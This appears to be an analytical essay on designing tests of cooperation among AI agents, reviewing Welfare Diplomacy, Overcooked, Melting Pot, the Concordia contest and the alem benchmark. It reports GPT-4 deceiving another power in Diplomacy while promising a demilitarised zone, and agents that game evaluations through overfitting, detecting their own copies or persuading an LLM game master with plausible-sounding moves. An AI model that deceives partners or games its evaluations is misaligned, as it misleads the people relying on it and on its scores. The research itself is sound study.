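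- A. There must be room for rational cooperation among all the players. Everyone must be able to gain by working together, and doing so must serve each player's own interest. In formal terms, some Nash equilibria must be better than others for at least one player and worse for none. Reaching the better ones must also take skill.
- B. Success must depend on abilities that help everybody more than on betrayal or on deals at other players' expense. Developers who train agents to score well will get whichever abilities the score rewards.
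- C. There must be real bargaining problems, in which players prefer different good outcomes and risk a worse one if they can't agree. Ruth and Daniel had this problem when each favoured a different plan for their report.

### Choosing situations as carefully as people

A game could meet all these conditions and still resemble nothing that people or AI agents do elsewhere. Egon Brunswik's *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) criticizes psychologists for being careful to test many people but testing them in very few situations. In a 1918 study, 63 judges estimated intelligence from photographs of only 12 people. In a newspaper story, a crowd could not tell a railway president from a criminal when the two sat on a stage. The crowd judged only two faces, so its failure is poor evidence about faces in general, however large the crowd was.

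To find out whether a result holds more widely, researchers need to repeat the test with new people and in new situations. Brunswik thought new situations might matter more, because situations probably differ from one another more than people do. Tests of language models also draw many decisions from few situations. The more than 50,000 decisions in *CoopEval*, for example, come from only four games.

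Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which the experimenter draws situations at random from the environment to which the results should apply, or at least builds situations that keep its main properties. To demonstrate it, he had an assistant stop a student 174 times during her daily routine. Each time, the student estimated the size of whatever she happened to be looking at, and the assistant then measured it. The Dutch diary researchers sampled social situations in much the same way.

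Most experimenters use systematic design instead. They vary a few factors and hold the rest constant, or combine every level of each factor with every level of the others. This makes causes easier to find, but it separates factors that occur together in life. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) quotes Brunswik's worry that such an experiment might be "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". Suppose a designer crosses whether the partner is the player's boss with whether the two will meet again. In a quarter of the test, the partner would be a boss whom the player will never see again, which is rare in any office.

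The choice of situations can change what an experiment appears to show. In research on overconfidence that Dhami and colleagues describe, people said which of two cities had more inhabitants and how sure they were. On questions the researchers had selected, people were right 52.9% of the time but 66.7% confident on average. On pairs drawn at random from a list of German cities, they were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident, so they were no longer overconfident. The researchers' explanation was that selected questions include too many cases in which a usually reliable clue points to the wrong city. Of nine studies that compared people's judgements of representative and unrepresentative cases, six found some difference and three found none.

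The mix of situations in a test can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent cooperates in 95% of low-conflict situations and 40% of high-conflict ones, while another cooperates in 80% of both. If half the test situations are high-conflict, the first agent averages 67.5% and ranks below the second. If only one in ten is, which is close to what the Dutch participants reported, the first agent averages 89.5% and ranks above the second.

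### What a representative test would need

Applied to cooperation, Brunswik's argument leads to five further requirements.

- The situations should be a sample from a domain that the designers state in advance, such as the work of small project teams. Otherwise nobody knows where a score is supposed to apply. Diaries could supply the sample, as could records of real situations.
- The partners should vary, because they are part of the situation. An agent that works well with copies of itself may fail with a partner who is slow or suspicious, so some partners should be held-out ones that its developers have never seen.
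- The players should be free to make commitments and change the rules, as Ruth and Daniel could when they wrote their report.
- Researchers should be able to separate cooperation from general competence, since a team may fail merely because its members can't do the job. Testing each agent alone on similar work gives a baseline.
- The situations should be hard to memorise, because colleagues seldom face a problem with a published solution.

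The domain is hard to state because nobody has a list of all the situations in which people could cooperate. According to Dhami and colleagues, even Brunswik conceded that he had not precisely defined the population that his student's 174 situations were meant to represent. Brunswik's former student Kenneth Hammond proposed the more practical method of inventing cases with the same statistical make-up as real ones. A game designer could match how often in real life interests conflict, partners meet again and one partner has more power, as well as how often these features occur together.

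Few researchers, even among Brunswik's followers, have combined the features of invented cases in a representative way. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 of the followers' studies that used such cases. Of these, 33 crossed every feature with every other, and only three combined features representatively.

### Where the requirements conflict

Realism makes an environment harder to control and its results harder to interpret. Brunswik wanted to let situations vary naturally and use statistics afterwards to separate the causes. But this takes many observations, and it fails when two features always occur together. If the boss sets the deadline in every office in the sample, no analysis can show whether people give way because of the boss or because of the deadline. An experimenter could find out by having a colleague set the deadline. Realistic detail also makes it harder to tell an uncooperative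 agent from a confused one, as Tilli noted.

Abstract games avoid these problems, but *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) points out that, logically, the results of abstract tests generalise only to abstract situations. A sensible compromise is Brunswik's "hybrid design". For example, researchers could sample 50 real disputes and run each one twice, with and without the chance to sign a binding agreement. They could then attribute the average difference in results to that chance, and generalise it to the kind of dispute they sampled.

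Letting players change the rules can make cooperation too easy to achieve or too hard to measure. If the contract is as ready-made as Ruth's, an agent that signs everything would do well. If the players have to write the contract themselves, cooperating becomes difficult again, but the designer can no longer work out the equilibria or the best joint result in advance.

Designers who want to prevent memorisation have to keep their test situations secret or replace them often. Either choice makes it harder for outsiders to check the test and to compare this year's scores with last year's. Agents that can learn from an environment may also learn its quirks. Mukobi and colleagues warn that systems overfitted to a benchmark may look more cooperative during evaluation than they are in use.

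Criterion B has its own limit because, as Dafoe and colleagues observe, some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones, and an agent may find it hard to learn one kind without the other. An agent that can make its promises credible can probably make its threats credible too. Designers can reduce the rewards for betrayal and bullying, but they can't build a test of commitment that only well-meaning agents will pass.

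### Standard Diplomacy fails all three criteria

In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers of the early 20th century and compete for 34 supply centres, the provinces that support their armies and fleets. Players give their units orders each spring and autumn. In winter they may build units if they have gained centres, and must remove some if they have lost them. A unit can't move into an occupied province without another unit's support, so players need allies. In the full version, they exchange private messages before they move. The first player to hold 18 centres wins.

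The game involves plenty of negotiation, but it is zero-sum because only one player can win. The payoffs add up to the same total whether the game is peaceful or bloody, so no outcome is better for everybody than any other, and the seven players have nothing to gain by cooperating as a group. The game therefore fails criterion A.

Diplomacy fails criterion B because any two players who work together are working against somebody else, and each has to prepare for the alliance to end. When the language model GPT-4 played all seven powers, its Austria assured Russia that it was leaving the province of Galicia as a demilitarised zone, but it was ordering its army in Galicia into Russian territory and sending another army to replace it.

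Criterion C requires that everybody have something to lose if they fail to agree. In standard Diplomacy, no outcome is worse than another for the whole group, so the seven players have no bargaining problem as a group. Smaller alliances may still have one, for instance over how to divide a defeated neighbour.

Despite these failures, the game can be useful for other research. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full version without special training, and uses it to study persuasion and aggressive play. Persuasion matters for cooperation, but in this game a player may persuade an ally to trust them in order to betray that ally.

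Dividing the prize differently is not enough to make Diplomacy a good test of cooperation. The online platform webDiplomacy shares a pot of points among the survivors when nobody wins outright, but the pot is fixed, so one player's gain is still another's loss. Mukobi and colleagues also considered ending the game after a fixed time and awarding points by a formula such as the square root of each player's number of centres. A player with five centres would then gain 0.21 points by taking a sixth but lose 0.24 by dropping to four, so an even gamble over one centre would not be worth taking. The total would no longer be fixed, but once the players had shared out the unclaimed centres, they could sit still until the end, and cooperating would take little skill.

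### Points for disarming

Mukobi and colleagues chose Welfare Diplomacy, which changes three rules. After each winter, players receive welfare points equal to their supply centres minus their units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, however many centres anyone holds. Players try to maximise their own points, and there is no winner, so nobody loses merely because a neighbour does well.

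A player with five centres scores 0 that year with five units, 3 with two units and 5 with none. If all seven players keep as many units as they have centres, nobody ever scores. If they divide the centres peacefully in the first year and then disband all their units, six of them hold five centres each and the seventh holds four. Over ten years, the six score 50 points each and the seventh scores 40.

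Disarming is risky, however. Suppose that France and Germany each hold five centres with two units, and so earn 3 points a year. Germany builds three more units, which cuts its score to zero that winter, and captures three French centres the next year. It then disbands the extra units and earns 8 − 2 = 6 points, while France earns 2 − 2 = 0. By the end of the second year, Germany has made up the 3 points it lost by building, and if nobody intervenes it will earn 3 extra points in every remaining year.

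### How punishment keeps the peace

Mukobi and colleagues used a simplified board to show that peace can be a Nash equilibrium. At least six players each start with one home centre and one unit. Each home borders an unclaimed centre, and the unclaimed centres all border one another. In the first year, each player moves into the unclaimed centre next door and so has two centres and one unit, which earns 1 point a year. In an agreed year, they all disband their units, and from then on each earns 2 points a year. If anybody breaks the agreement, the others rebuild their armies and take that player's centres.

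In a ten-year game, players who disband in the first winter end with 20 points each, and players who wait until the last winter end with 11. Both arrangements are equilibria and disbanding early is better for everyone, as criterion A requires. Disbanding early also takes more skill, because the players must then be able to organise a joint response to an attack. While everyone stays armed, there is little to enforce, because no single player can capture an occupied centre.

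The table compares the points of two players, one who honors the agreement and one who keeps their unit in the agreed year and builds a second.

| | Agreed year | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the agreement** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Breaks it** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In the first year, the cheat has two centres and two units and scores nothing. In the second, the cheat seizes two undefended centres and cuts their army to one unit, which they disband in the third. By then the other players have rebuilt their armies, and in the fourth year they take all four of the cheat's centres. Cheating earns 7 points over the four years, compared with 8 for honesty.

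If the game ends before the cheat is punished, the cheat finishes ahead, 7 to 6. So only an agreement to disarm exactly two years before the end fails. With one year left, a player has too little time to gain from cheating.

The proof assumes that the other players will punish a cheater. It doesn't show that they would want to, and they might not, because rebuilding an army uses up welfare points. It also covers only one player cheating at a time, so two or three players might still profit by attacking together. The full board may have similar peaceful equilibria, but this is a conjecture.

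For criterion C, Mukobi and colleagues altered the simplified board so that two players border the same unclaimed centre. Either can take it, leaving the other without. Both outcomes are Pareto-efficient equilibria, but each player prefers the one in which they get the centre. The researchers expect similar disputes on the real board in the Balkans, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey compete for four unclaimed centres.

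### Nash welfare

To compare whole games, researchers need a single figure for how well a group did. A sum doesn't show how evenly the points were divided, since three players who earn (4, 4, 4) and three who earn (10, 1, 1) both total 12. Nash welfare multiplies the payoffs instead, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the first group and 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 for the second. Strictly, it multiplies each player's gain over a "disagreement point", usually what they would get without an agreement. Mukobi and colleagues set this point at zero and used each player's average welfare points per year as the payoff.

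They then took the seventh root of the product, because there are seven players, which converts it back to points per year. For the groups of three, the cube roots are 4 and about 2.2. The peaceful division of the full board, in which six players get 5 points a year and the seventh gets 4, scores about 4.84.

Choosing this measure means taking a position on which outcomes are better. Stastny and colleagues' agents disagreed over payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), which both have a product of 4, so they are equally good by Nash welfare. Nash welfare is also zero whenever one player earns nothing. If six players earn 5 points a year and the seventh earns nothing, the score is the same as if nobody had scored.

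### Peaceful but easy to exploit

In 2023 Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Each model played five ten-year games in which it controlled all seven powers (self-play). According to the paper's abstract, the most advanced models achieved high welfare, but only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 scored above a program that picked its moves at random.

Allowing more rounds of messages tended to raise Nash welfare, and removing messages reduced it sharply. The models' basic competence at the game hardly changed, so the difference probably came from cooperation. GPT-4 players also took far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. This supports criterion B, but it shows only that GPT-4 responded to the new rules and instructions, not that playing by them would make an agent more cooperative.

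A peaceful group can still be easy to exploit. Exploitability is how much a player or small coalition can gain by departing from the strategy that everyone else follows. For single players, it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Calculating it exactly would require finding the best possible attack, so Mukobi and colleagues built one attacker and measured its gains. The attacker began by playing as peacefully as GPT-4. Once the other players had ten or fewer units left, or three years had passed, it switched to a program trained to conquer territory in standard Diplomacy. When it held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it disarmed again and collected welfare points.

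A single attacker could profit. With two attackers, the measured gain was smaller because they had to share the conquests and the researchers counted only the less successful attacker's gain. The victims were very trusting. In one game, Germany had captured an English home centre and England had no units left, but GPT-4, playing England, still reasoned that Germany was upholding its non-aggression pacts. In another, Turkey lost every centre to Russia but remained optimistic about everyone's commitment to peace.

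The self-play score alone would not have revealed this, because an agent that disarms when it has good reason to trust the others gets the same score as one that always disarms. GPT-4 behaved more like the second, much as the models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* kept contributing to a common fund when it gained them nothing. But the agents also failed to move or support their units against plausible attacks. An equally trusting agent with better tactics would have lost less, so exploitability partly measures military skill. The researchers ran only one game for each attacker or pair of attackers, so the size of the gains is uncertain. A model that withstood this attacker might also still lose to a more skilled one.

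These models are now three years old. Later researchers have mostly used the rules for other purposes. *DSGBench* (2025) includes Welfare Diplomacy in a set of strategic games for language-model agents, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses it to evaluate machine translation. Nobody appears to have published results from the exploitation test on current models, so it is unclear whether they would punish an attacker.

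The games in the translation study last only four in-game years, which may change the players' incentives. On the simplified board, the agreement that a player can profit from breaking is the one to disarm in the second year.

### What Welfare Diplomacy still lacks

The redesign meets criterion A on the simplified board and probably on the full one. It does well on three of the four conditions that Dafoe and colleagues set, since players who stay fully armed score nothing, most of the 2023 models cooperated poorly, and Nash welfare gives a usable measure. The fourth condition, learnability, is untested because Mukobi and colleagues did not train any models on the game.

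The game only partly meets criterion B. Peace doesn't require betrayal, but it depends on a credible threat, and joint attacks remain a danger. Members of the online Diplomacy community who read the rules expected late betrayals and thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree early and keep their word. None of them had played the new version, so no one yet knows what skilled play looks like.

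As for criterion C, the rules create bargaining problems, but GPT-4 hardly bargained. In one game, Austria announced a move towards Bulgaria and dropped it as soon as Turkey said it wanted the province. Researchers learn little about an agent's bargaining skill if its partners give way at once.

Welfare Diplomacy does less well on the requirements that follow from Brunswik's argument. Every game takes place on one map, and Mukobi and colleagues say it is unclear how well findings from Diplomacy transfer to the real world. Redesigning a single game can't solve this, because it would still be a sample of one. Covering many situations with games like this would also be expensive. Most games used more than three million tokens, so the researchers played only five for each condition.

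Players can make promises but can't bind themselves to keep them. The designers considered letting players trade welfare points directly, which would have allowed them to reward one another for disarming, but left the option out. The game therefore doesn't reward an agent's skill at devising enforceable treaties. A game could include binding treaties and point transfers, but it would be more complicated to analyze.

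Researchers could also do more to separate cooperation from competence. To check whether a language model can play standard Diplomacy at all, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) has it play France, with neutral agents playing the other six powers and negotiation switched off. With a similar check in Welfare Diplomacy, researchers could compare models of equal tactical skill and see which still fell to the attacker.

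The new scoring gives some protection against memorisation, since much of the published advice on Diplomacy is about how to conquer. But models may still carry over habits from the standard game. GPT-4, playing Austria, wrote that it needed to stay competitive with France, the leader in welfare points, although the game has no winner. The rules and the program have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them.

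The most obvious gap is in the range of partners. In self-play, the same model decides for all seven powers when to disarm and who should have Bulgaria, and the attackers add only hostile strangers. Neither setup tests how a model handles a well-meaning partner who wants to disarm two years later or won't give up Bulgaria. Mukobi and colleagues call for tests with a wider range of agents.

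## Does success with unfamiliar partners and situations show a general ability to cooperate?

Testing an agent with partners it has never met is stricter than testing it in self-play, and also putting it in a world it has never seen is stricter still. AI researchers have built several tests of both kinds since 2019. How much an agent's success on them shows depends on how different the new partners and worlds are from those it practised with.

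### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Programs can also be trained by self-play, learning a game by playing against copies of themselves. Some programs trained this way have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why self-play works less well when the players have to cooperate.

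Suppose a program is designed to assume that the other player will always make the best reply. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake helps the program. For example, a move that earns it 3 points against the best reply might earn 7 when a human replies badly. If the two players share a score, a mistake by the program's partner hurts them both. The program might choose a move that leads to 8 points if its human partner finds the best reply, but the human replies differently and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

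Cooperation can fail even when the partner has made no mistake, because programs that train together can settle on a private code. In Hanabi, a card game of limited hints, some programs learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it. Every serving earns both of them 20 points. The researchers built five small kitchens, including one where the cooks easily get in each other's way and one where neither can finish a dish alone. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other learning agents. Another trained with a rough model of a human player that the researchers had built from recordings of people playing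 together.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone going round in one direction for a given part of the task. When people went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave in.

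The advantage of the human model was smaller with real people than with a simulated human partner, and the researchers suspect this is because people adapt. In the most cramped kitchen, self-play agents always carried soup away by the same route, even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. This raised the team's score, although only the person had adapted. The joint score of a person and an agent can therefore make a rigid agent look like a better partner than it is.

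### More partners and more kitchens

One remedy is to train the agent in several ways of doing the job. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent that had learned a varied set of conventions beat the average score of people paired with an expert human, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The convention that ordinary self-play produces worked well in only half of the situations where conventions mattered.

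A partner may also want something that the game doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and sets out to make tomato soup, which takes many extra moves in that kitchen. An agent that had practised only with partners who made onion soup spoiled this plan. Onion soup was quicker, so the agent was right by the game's score, but most people would call a colleague who did this unhelpful.

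Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent in many different kitchens, so that habits suited to a single kitchen would be of little use to it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues later did this, using self-play across many kitchens to produce agents that worked well with new human partners. Their experiment was unusual, as more than 700 papers use Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners but almost all of them neglect new environments.

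Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the situations. They first trained a set of agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, and kept versions from early, middle and late in training so that the set would include both weak and skilled agents. They then trained a new agent to work with all these partners in many kitchens. This agent also had to predict what would happen next, which is hard without some idea of what the partner will do.

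The researchers began with a simpler task, in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two places. Agents trained with a single arrangement failed when the places moved, even if they had practised with many partners. Agents trained by self-play on many arrangements coped with new places but did worse with a new partner. When the places and the partner were both new, they did about half as well as the agent trained with varied places and partners.

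The results in Overcooked were similar. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 newly generated kitchens, where the new agent did best. It also did best on average in the five original kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of its rivals had. When 73 people played with six types of agent in two of these original kitchens, they scored highest with the new agent and rated it the most adaptable.

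This is clear progress since 2019. But all the kitchens have the same rules, actions and rewards, and differ only in their starting arrangement. An agent that succeeds in the 100 new kitchens can make soup with a stranger in an unfamiliar layout, but it might still be unable to help with a different task, such as washing up.

### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Overcooked has only two players, who always want the same thing. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a wider set of tests, with two to sixteen players whose interests agree, conflict or do both. They compare the problem of unfamiliar partners to one faced by a company that makes self-driving cars. Its cars have to work well alongside unfamiliar drivers, and the company can't know whether they will be a small minority on the road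 or the majority.

Melting Pot separates a world from the players in it. The substrate is the world itself, including the map, the objects and the rules for what happens when somebody acts. The background population is a set of ready-made players, or bots. A substrate with a particular background population makes a scenario. In Clean-up, the orchard beside a polluted river, a test goes as follows:

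1. The developers train their agents in the orchard for as long as they like, with one another as partners.
2. The testers separately train bots to behave in chosen ways. They reward a bot for particular events, such as cleaning the river, and then join the resulting behaviours with simple code. One of their bots cleans only if other players are cleaning.
3. The testers put agents and bots in the orchard together. The agents have never met these bots and get no further training.
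4. The score is the average reward of the tested agents. The bots' rewards don't count.

In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the bots. Five agents might share the orchard with two bots that never clean, to test whether the agents can keep the river clean despite the free-riders. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the agents. A single agent among six bots that take turns cleaning would have to notice the custom and join in. An agent could do well in one mode and badly in the other, for instance if it enforces its own customs but never learns those of others.

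Another mode, "universalization", fills every place with copies of one agent, which exposes agents that rely on others to do a particular job. In a substrate where players carry molecules to keep two chemical reactions going, one group of agents did well with one another and with bots, but badly with copies of themselves. Some had learned specialised roles that worked only if other players filled the remaining ones.

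The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. The researchers trained agents with three learning methods, each in a selfish version, which maximised the agent's own reward, and a "prosocial" version, which maximised the group's average. In the Stag Hunt and one other coordination game, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but their scores fell nearly to the level of random play with unfamiliar bots. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean-up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Overall, the selfish agents scored higher.

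This ranking depends on whose reward counts. As a secondary measure, Leibo and colleagues looked at the bots' rewards in scenarios where bots made up at least half of the players. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. If cooperation means improving joint welfare, the main score is incomplete because it leaves out the bots' rewards. An agent can also raise its score by taking advantage of a generous bot.

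The scores also measure learning methods more than individual agents. What an agent can see and do differs between substrates, so an agent trained in the orchard cannot take part in the Stag Hunt, and the researchers had to train a new group of agents for every substrate. A high average therefore shows that a learning method produces good players for worlds in which they can practise first, not that any one agent can cooperate in all of them.

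### Did the contest winners need to cooperate?

Melting Pot has since grown to more than 250 scenarios, and its developers have used it for a contest among 23 teams. The final round tested their entries in 51 held-out scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the highest-scoring entries were also the most cooperative.

The contest's organisers had marked each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following a convention. Some demands always occurred together, so Tešić and colleagues couldn't separate their effects. They removed the duplicates and every demand that wasn't associated with lower scores, because a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven demands remained, including being a visitor.

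For each entry, they then estimated an ability for each of the seven demands and a "base chance", which represents how well the entry does when a demand is absent. All these numbers lie between 0 and 1. The model gives the entry's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one for each demand:

factor = the entry's ability, if the scenario makes the demand; the base chance, if it doesn't

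Because the factors multiply, a strong ability in one area cannot make up for a weak one in another. In an invented example, entry A has a high base chance but is bad at reciprocity, while entry B has a low base chance but is good at reciprocity.

| | Base chance | Reciprocity | Expected score with no demands | Expected score when reciprocity is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry A** | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
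| **Entry B** | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

With no demands, A's expected score is 0.95 to the seventh power, or 0.70. When a scenario requires reciprocity, one of the seven factors becomes 0.40 and the score drops to 0.29. If half of the scenarios require reciprocity, A averages 0.50 and B 0.31, so A scores much higher even though B is twice as good at reciprocity. In practice, the researchers knew the scores and the demands, and had to estimate the abilities and base chances that would best explain the scores.

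The real contest looked somewhat like this example. The entries with higher scores had significantly higher base chances. Some of them also had stronger cooperative abilities than entries further down, but several lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions, at reciprocity, or at the demand the organisers labelled "prosocial newcomers". The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness and coping with time pressure. According to the contest's report, the winner was a hand-written program with rules for each substrate. Such a program can do well with unfamiliar bots because its rules were written for the substrate in which it meets them.

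Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. The base chances support this, but a high base chance may instead reflect general competence, such as finding apples quickly, which is useful in every scenario. The analysis also didn't allow for differences between substrates, so a scenario without demands may have been easy because its substrate was easy to learn. And some demands occurred in so few scenarios that the estimates of the matching abilities are imprecise. The evidence shows that a high score didn't guarantee cooperative ability, but it is too weak to show that the top teams set out to avoid cooperating.

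### The same design in words

Agents in Melting Pot can't talk to one another. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in late 2024 that applied the same design to language models. The contest used Concordia, a platform for text-based simulations. An agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it wants to do in its own words. Another program, the game master, uses a language model to decide what happens next.

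The organisers wrote five substrates and labelled each one, before the contest began, with the abilities they expected it to require.

| Substrate | Situation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
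| Haggling | Fruit merchants negotiate prices | negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike or to keep earning wages | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | negotiation, persuasion |

A total of 197 people took part, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent had to run on Gemma 2, a small language model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The teams wrote the code around the model, which determined, for instance, what the agent remembered and what it asked the model before acting. Requiring the same model stopped teams with more money from buying a better one, but it also means that the results describe only one small model, which newer models have long since overtaken.

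During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score. The final test used 14 held-out scenarios with different times, places and numbers of players, and unfamiliar co-players. As in Melting Pot, the agent was in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others.

The organisers decided in advance which strategies in each substrate were cooperative and which were not, and the scoring depends on that decision. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains that others shared. A scoring program, also based on a language model, then turned the events of each run into points for each agent. The organisers rescaled the points so that 0 was the lowest possible score in the scenario and 1 the highest.

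The agents averaged 0.426. In one scenario the average came close to 0.9, but in most it was far lower. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline, and most of the others did no better or significantly worse. No people played the scenarios, so it is unclear how a person would have scored, and a negotiator can't be expected to reach the theoretical maximum every time.

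Smith and colleagues used the tags to find out what the agents were bad at. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the scenarios test the abilities they were meant to test. But five substrates are too few to separate the effects of eight tags. Only Reality Show has the tag for following conventions, and only Pub Coordination has those for coordination, hidden information and social networks. If agents did badly in Pub Coordination, we can't tell from the tags whether they were bad at coordinating, at guessing what others knew, or at something else in that substrate. Brunswik had the same worry about features that always occur together.

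The final round showed how much a ranking can depend on the partners. The five best agents and the rational agent played one another. The agent that had come first in the held-out scenarios now came last in the organisers' main ranking, below the rational agent, and an agent that had previously placed fourth won. The main ranking is noisy when agents are close, and the former leader came fourth of six under other ways of counting, but it did not come near the top under any of them.

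Several contestants reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues give no figures for the drop, but suggest that the agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice scenarios. Other differences may also have contributed. Some of the final scenarios included uncooperative co-players, while all those in development were inclined to cooperate, and contestants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through. Without scores for the same agents against the same kind of partners, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity.

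A few teams designed their agents around the structure of the test. One agent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, which is useful when most of the players are copies. Another changed its strategy according to whether it seemed to be a resident or a visitor. Neither finished in the top half, so these designs did not help much, but they show that a test with held-out scenarios can have a predictable form, which developers can exploit without knowing the details.

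### What text adds and what remains a game

Text gives agents some of the freedom that Ruth and Daniel had in their office. In one haggling session, a seller admitted that her apples were bruised, said they would still make a good pie, and lowered her price from one and a half coins each to one and a quarter. A payoff table can't include what she said about the apples. Agents can also explain a refusal, make a promise or propose something the designers hadn't thought of.

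The designers still set the payoffs and decide, before anyone plays, which strategies count as cooperative. Reality Show is a series of classic matrix games with conversation between them, so a model trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma will recognise the underlying problem despite the story.

Unlike matrix games, the contest relies on a game master, a language model that determines what happens. If an elder writes that she will win over her village with a speech, the model determines whether the villagers are convinced. Its ruling reflects what usually happens in the text it learned from, which may differ from what villagers would do. An agent might therefore score well by making its actions sound plausible. The contest doesn't show how often this happened. To find out, researchers could give the same moves to several game masters, including humans, and compare the outcomes.

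### Worlds with adjustable demands

Both contests had a fixed set of worlds, which developers could study. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced alem, a benchmark that generates a new world for every run. Agents explore, gather materials, make tools, trade and fight monsters over nine levels. The program also generates the tasks that require agents to work together. For example, a particular rock might need two agents to strike it at the same moment, or one agent to start mining it and another to finish within a short time. These requirements and their locations change from world to world, so agents can't simply memorise them.

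A single number, α, controls how hard it is to coordinate. Every agent has a speciality and always succeeds at jobs that match it. Other agents succeed at those jobs with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on the easy setting (α = 0.3) and 10% on the hard one (α = 0.9). A higher α also means that more tasks require the whole team and that agents have less time to finish what another agent has started. The map stays the same, so researchers can make coordination harder without changing the rest of the world.

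Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models and counted rewards for coordination separately from other rewards. They compared the models with agents trained in alem for a billion steps. The table shows results on the hard setting as a percentage of the maximum reward.

| Team | Other tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
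| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Trained agents | 13.6 | 17.6 |

The language models averaged about 6% of the total reward. GPT-5.4 was almost as good as Gemini at the ordinary tasks but earned only a quarter as much from coordination, less than a much smaller Gemma model. Its agents traded with one another more than those of any other model, so the gap wasn't due to unwillingness to help. Separate scores for ordinary tasks and coordination are useful because a single total would have hidden this contrast. They also partly meet the requirement that a test should separate cooperation from general competence, which the Melting Pot contest did not meet.

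The models relied heavily on messages to coordinate. When the researchers switched messages off, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its score for other tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8 to 3.8, while its score for other tasks rose slightly.

The difficulty setting had little effect on most of the language models tested. They averaged about 6% on the easy, medium and hard settings, probably because they coordinated too rarely for the stricter conditions to matter. But the trained agents got worse as coordination became harder. So alem can't yet measure how much difficulty most of the language models can cope with.

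All but two of the teams in these tests were made up of copies of one model, so the models faced new worlds with partners as familiar as in self-play. One mixed team had three Gemma models, and the other had Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. Each earned within 0.1 percentage points of the average for its members' single-model teams. The models didn't fail with unfamiliar partners as the Overcooked agents had, perhaps because they could explain their plans in ordinary language. But two teams are not much evidence, and scores were so low that there was little teamwork for an unfamiliar partner to disrupt.

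Alem also makes some parts of cooperation easy. Each model receives text stating which nearby tasks need several agents and what those tasks require, so it doesn't have to notice for itself that somebody needs help, the way Daniel did when Ruth's drafts stopped arriving. And the agents have little reason to exploit one another, so the benchmark mostly tests whether they can work together, not whether they will when their interests conflict.

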